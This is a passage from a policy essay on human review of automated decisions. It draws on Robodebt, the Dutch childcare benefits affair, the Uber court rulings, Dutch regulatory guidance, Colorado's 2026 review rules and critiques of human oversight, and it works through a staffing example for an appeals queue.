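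Replacing the software with an official might not have helped. In a 2015 pilot, officers applied averaging by hand. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation, but senior officials went ahead. So the false debts came from a rule that people chose, and software let them apply it to far more people. An official who followed the rule would have sent the woman in the example the same bill for $3,575. She needed someone who would ask her employer for the payslips, or who could refuse to demand the money without them.

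The government accepted nearly all of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, at least in principle. One is that agencies should avoid language and conduct that add to the shame of receiving benefits, and be sensitive to people's financial and other stress. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times in total. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed this decision in February 2025. In September 2025, six years after Amato won her case, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

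### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance to cover part of what they pay a nursery or childminder, and they pay the rest themselves. For years, the benefits office of the tax administration held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole contribution was entitled to nothing. Suppose that care costs €15,000 a year, the benefit covers €13,500, and the parent can prove that she paid €1,300 of her €1,500 contribution. Under this rule, the office would reclaim all €13,500, whereas reducing the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove would mean reclaiming €180.

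From 2013 the office also used a self-learning model to score families' applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores before the office took action. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection regulator later found this use unlawful. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who examined these cases did not learn why the model had scored them highly, so they had no reasons to check the score against.

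Other families got into trouble for reasons other than a score. In the case known as CAF 11, a team of officials suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the agency, without first establishing that any particular family had done wrong. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that when families objected, officials asked for documents that parents had already sent, did not tell them which proof was missing, and left many without a decision for over a year.

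Officials also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence. The label barred them from an ordinary repayment plan, so people with the largest debts could get the least relief. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote in an internal memo in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards the CAF 11 parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice.

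Human judges with authority and legal training mostly ruled against the parents who went to court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed a proportionate reduction all along. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. A parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam had already concluded, in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), that the office, ministers, parliament and judges had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

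These judges had more discretion than they thought, and did not use it. *Blind to People and Law*, the February 2024 report of a later parliamentary inquiry, described a political climate in which fear of fraud outweighed concern for people who had made a small mistake. In such a climate, officials may read even a flexible rule harshly, so a council that gives its reviewers discretion cannot assume they will be lenient.

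### Repair through personal contact

The Dutch government tried to repair the harm by giving parents the personal attention they had not received. Each parent who applies gets a personal case handler, who goes through what happened in each year. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and relief from many debts, and can claim more if their losses were higher. Their children can receive up to €10,000. Municipalities offer help with housing, health, work, debts and family life.

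SGH, a foundation set up with affected parents, offers another route to further compensation. A trained volunteer listens to the parent's account of what the affair did to her life and helps her turn it into a claim. The process also offers a kind of recognition, and it is the closest either country has to a procedure designed around being heard, although it comes long after the decision.

The personal approach has been slow. About 70,000 parents applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them by 2025. Many waited years for a full assessment, then waited again when they objected to it. Some had to repeat a painful story to several officials. In December 2024, almost eight years after her memo, Palmen became the minister in charge of the repair. In January 2025 a committee, again led by van Dam, advised the government to simplify and speed up the process.

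A kind case handler cannot give back the years a parent spent repaying money she did not owe, and a long wait may feel like more of the same treatment. Some parents might have preferred a quick standard payment and no conversation. Others wanted an official to understand and admit what had happened to them. Nobody randomly assigned parents to a case handler or a cheque in the post, so we can't tell from the repair operation how much the contact itself helped.

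### Officials, rules and software

The two affairs went wrong at different points, and software was responsible for only some of them.

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Matched the data and raised averaged debts on a huge scale | Scored applications for risk, partly by nationality |
| Rules chosen by people | Averaging as proof of a debt | All or nothing; the "intent or gross negligence" label |
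| Harsh conduct by people | Threats from a minister; pressure from debt collectors | Mass stops without individual proof; repeated demands for documents |
| Officials without enough discretion | Officers who had to accept the average | Officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule |
| People who tried to help | Taylor, Carney and other tribunal members | Palmen and the Ombudsman |

A person who had dealt with the Dutch benefits office would have little reason to think that humans treat people better than machines do. But some people in Australia got justice by appealing to a different human, outside the office that made the decision. These cases suggest that people needed a particular kind of human reviewer, one who was independent of the first decision, would look at new evidence, and could set the rule aside if it was unlawful or the result was out of all proportion.

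These records document failures, and they overrepresent the people who suffered most. Inquiries look for witnesses who were seriously harmed, journalists report the worst cases, and people whose problem was settled in one call to a helpful officer have no reason to testify. We therefore cannot work out how many officials were harsh by counting the harsh ones in the files. Some severe harm is also missing, because people who died, became homeless or were too ashamed to complain may have left no account. The records are strongest as evidence of what could happen and how, and much weaker as evidence of how often it did.

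These cases also do not show the effect of officials' manners alone. Nearly everyone who met a rude or indifferent official was also facing a false or excessive debt. Their distress came from both, and from losing the money, and no inquiry could determine how much each contributed.

### Stress, stigma and loss of autonomy

Research on administrative burden helps explain why an appeal can hurt even if it succeeds. Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey (2015) divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what help exists and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and journeys. Psychological costs include stigma, the stress of the process, and the loss of autonomy people feel when an agency intrudes on their lives and tells them what to do.

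The tenant would face all three. She has to learn what a fraud-risk score is and whom to ask about it, then get a letter from an employer she left in March. She also lies awake because the rent is due (stress), hides the council's envelope from her neighbour (stigma), and has to explain to a stranger how she spent each week of the spring (loss of autonomy).

A reviewer's conduct can reduce some of these harms more than others. A courteous official who starts by saying that employers often report wages wrongly can spare the tenant much of the stigma. Letting her choose between a call and a visit gives her back a little autonomy. But the largest harm is stress, which comes mostly from not having the rent money. Even a compassionate reviewer can do little about that without the power to continue the payments while the council considers the appeal.

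There is some evidence that demands on claimants cause psychological harm. When Denmark suspended many obligations for unemployed people in the spring of 2020, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2021) found that benefit recipients' psychological wellbeing improved. The pandemic changed much else at the same time, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding concerns how much an agency demands of people, and would presumably apply whether the demands came from a person or a program.

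Governments sometimes impose this kind of burden deliberately. Herd and Moynihan call it "policymaking by other means", because a government can reduce the number of people who claim a benefit by making it unpleasant to claim. Leaving out the telephone number saved Centrelink staff time and made it harder for people to object. In such an agency, training reviewers to be kind would do little good, since fewer people would reach them.

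### Uber's symbolic humans

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention but does not specify how much the human must do. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how this was tested in three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023. The court held that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

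Uber argued that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before closing an account. The court was not convinced that this review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. The ruling did not restore their accounts or give them a sympathetic hearing.

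The Amsterdam court asked what the humans contributed, which is a better test than public opinion. In experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, a court where a human had the final say seemed as fair as one with a human judge, even if that human barely looked at the case. Under the Amsterdam ruling, a company cannot escape the law on automated decisions by employing someone who barely looks at the cases.

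### The Dutch regulator on meaningful intervention

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) tried to define a useful human contribution in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The document deals mainly with people who take part before a decision is final, though AP notes that the same points are relevant when someone asks for a human afterwards. It groups its advice under the human, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance.

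Most of the advice is about the conditions that let a person disagree with software. Reviewers should be able to consider facts the algorithm lacks, such as the dentist's appointment that explains why a warehouse worker clocked in late. They should understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, have enough time, and be free to reject a result without punishment. AP cites Polish employment offices, where staff learned from a handbook that the system would record any change they made. They rarely changed its results because they were afraid of being blamed.

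AP also warns about the reviewer's screen. A red risk score suggests guilt, and whatever a person sees first tends to anchor their judgment. To find out whether reviewers still think for themselves, an organisation can ask them to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, or insert false results and see who notices. It can also count how often reviewers overrule the software, although a low count might mean either that they defer to it or that it is usually right.

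In the document, AP asks which human qualities an algorithm lacks when a decision has to take dignity into account, and lists scholars' answers, including empathy, conscience and experience. It groups these under "discretion", which it thinks may protect human dignity. It wants training to cover the social skills that a decision requires and how a request for more information affects the person who receives it. One of its examples is a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, before an online form replaced the visits.

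This comes closer than most official texts to what the interviewees wanted. Still, AP treats empathy mainly as a way to improve the decision, by letting the reviewer see what the form left out. It describes its questions as guidance rather than a checklist and sets no standard for how the reviewer should speak to the person, so an official could satisfy nearly all of it without speaking to them.

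### Colorado's rules on human review

Colorado has gone into more detail than most governments. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 in May 2026, and the official bill summary includes a right to request meaningful human review after an automated system contributes to an adverse decision. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules draft rules for August, comments until late October, and a start on 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

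The official draft of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is unusually specific about the reviewer:

- The reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did, wherever this is feasible.
- The reviewer must know the subject well enough for the harm at stake, and have training in accuracy and objectivity.
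- Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation.
- Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.

People must be able to explain why they want a review and send evidence. The organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and answer within 45, giving reasons that address the evidence instead of repeating the system's general logic. Where possible, it must suspend the decision in the meantime, which would relieve stress that polite treatment cannot relieve.

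The right applies only as far as a review is "commercially reasonable". The Department would weigh the cost of the review against factors including the harm to the person and whether it can be undone. Under the draft, if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, a review counts as reasonable unless the organisation proves otherwise.

Three examples in the draft show how much a review could vary. In the first, software advises a property company not to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, but the tenant has proof that she was not at fault, and the reviewer has to consider it. In the second, the tenant's data are correct and her record is spotless, so the reviewer has to check whether the software malfunctioned. In the third, a shopper is refused a store credit card, and the reviewer may end the review after confirming that the software worked properly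 and that the shopper's credit score was too low.

The shopper has had a human review, but no human has considered her circumstances. If she had lost her job because of an illness and had since recovered, nobody would need to find out. This may be a reasonable way to save effort on a store card decision, but it means that a right to human review can be satisfied by checking only the automated system.

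Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules demand too much, because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. Under the August draft's interpretation, the statute also requires the reviewer to consider relevant available evidence. Without this requirement, the authority to override would be of little use. On the other side, Contestability's *Making review rights usable* asked for reasons that a person can check and dispute, such as four recorded months of experience when the minimum is twelve, instead of only a category such as "employment information".

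According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney general adopted a revised version of the rules on 19 November 2026. It keeps the limits of 10 and 45 days and the ban on AI assistance. It also makes token involvement in the original decision harder to pass off as human judgment. If a hiring manager saw an applicant's score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the manager examined other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Staney adds that the rules were not yet final in early December and a court had paused enforcement while it considered a challenge by the AI company xAI.

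### Rules about manner

Neither the Dutch guidance nor the Colorado Department of Law's August draft requires a reviewer to be polite, respectful or compassionate. The closest provision in the Colorado draft is a rule about informational justice, which requires notices and responses to avoid jargon and be understandable to the people who receive them. It includes a slight concern for the person, since this must be done "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of each recipient.

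Rules about how officials treat people exist elsewhere. Australia's Public Service Act 1999 requires government employees to treat everyone "with respect and courtesy", and the European Ombudsman's code of good administrative behaviour for EU officials has an article on courtesy. These rules apply to public servants in general, whether or not software was used in a decision.

| | Power to change the result | Competence | Manner |
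|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam rulings | More than a symbolic role | Counts as evidence of a real role | Not covered |
| AP's guidance | Yes, without fear of punishment | Knowledge of the subject and the algorithm | Empathy and social skills mentioned, no standard set |
| Colorado's August draft | Yes, free from steering | Subject knowledge and training | Understandable messages only |
| Australian Public Service Act | Not covered | Care and diligence | Respect and courtesy |

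The Australian duty was in force throughout Robodebt. An officer could have obeyed it in every call by greeting people warmly and hearing them out, while still confirming false debts. The duty covers how individuals treat others, not a policy of accepting averaged income or a letter that omits a telephone number. Lawmakers may have good reason to regulate authority and competence first, since an inspector can check whether a reviewer had the power to cancel a debt far more easily than whether she was kind. But some parts of respectful treatment are just as easy to check. A rule could require reviewers to give their names, offer a conversation before refusing, and answer each point the person raised.

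### Why human oversight often fails

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that stronger duties for reviewers will work. He compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often follow wrong recommendations, override right ones, or do either more readily for some groups than for others. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed these problems. Green concludes that people cannot do the job these policies give them.

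Worse, Green argues, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the human in charge, then blame that human when something goes wrong. AP records a similar warning that reviewers can end up as a superficial fix for a process that was flawed from the start. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they use it. The public should be able to examine both the justification and the evidence.

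Green's argument is strongest where a reviewer makes the same kind of judgment as the software from the same information, as the Dutch officials did with unexplained risk scores. It is weaker where the person appealing brings new information. A reviewer could see that Amato's pay records did not support a debt of $2,754 without being better than an algorithm at prediction. The prior justification Green proposes should also have stopped averaging, and so helped people who never appealed, because the government's own lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

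### Staff and time

Even a well-chosen reviewer can judge only a limited number of cases well in a day. AP cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each item, and warns that case targets leave reviewers too little time to judge. An official who hears about eviction, illness and debt all day may also start listening less to protect herself. Because reviewers make decisions with grave consequences for others, AP recommends giving them support, such as a confidential adviser and colleagues who share responsibility.

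Attention and speed conflict partly because reviewers' hours are limited. Suppose that the tenant's council has four reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for appeals, and that 100 appeals arrive every week. A file check takes 20 minutes, so the reviewers could check every file in about 33 of their 120 hours. A proper hearing takes two hours, including the preparation and a reasoned letter. If everyone gets one, the council can hold 60 a week, and the queue grows by 40. After ten weeks, 400 people are waiting, and a tenant who joins the queue will wait almost seven weeks, slightly longer than Colorado's limit of 45 days. Giving everyone a hearing, the most respectful procedure, would therefore leave her without rent money for the longest time.

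The council could do better by combining the two. If the file check reveals an obvious error in 60 of the 100 cases, reviewers can restore those payments at once and spend 80 hours on hearings for the other 40 people. The total is about 113 hours, which the staff can manage. This works only if reviewers use the quick check to grant appeals, never to refuse them, so that nobody loses an appeal without the chance to speak to the person who decides it.
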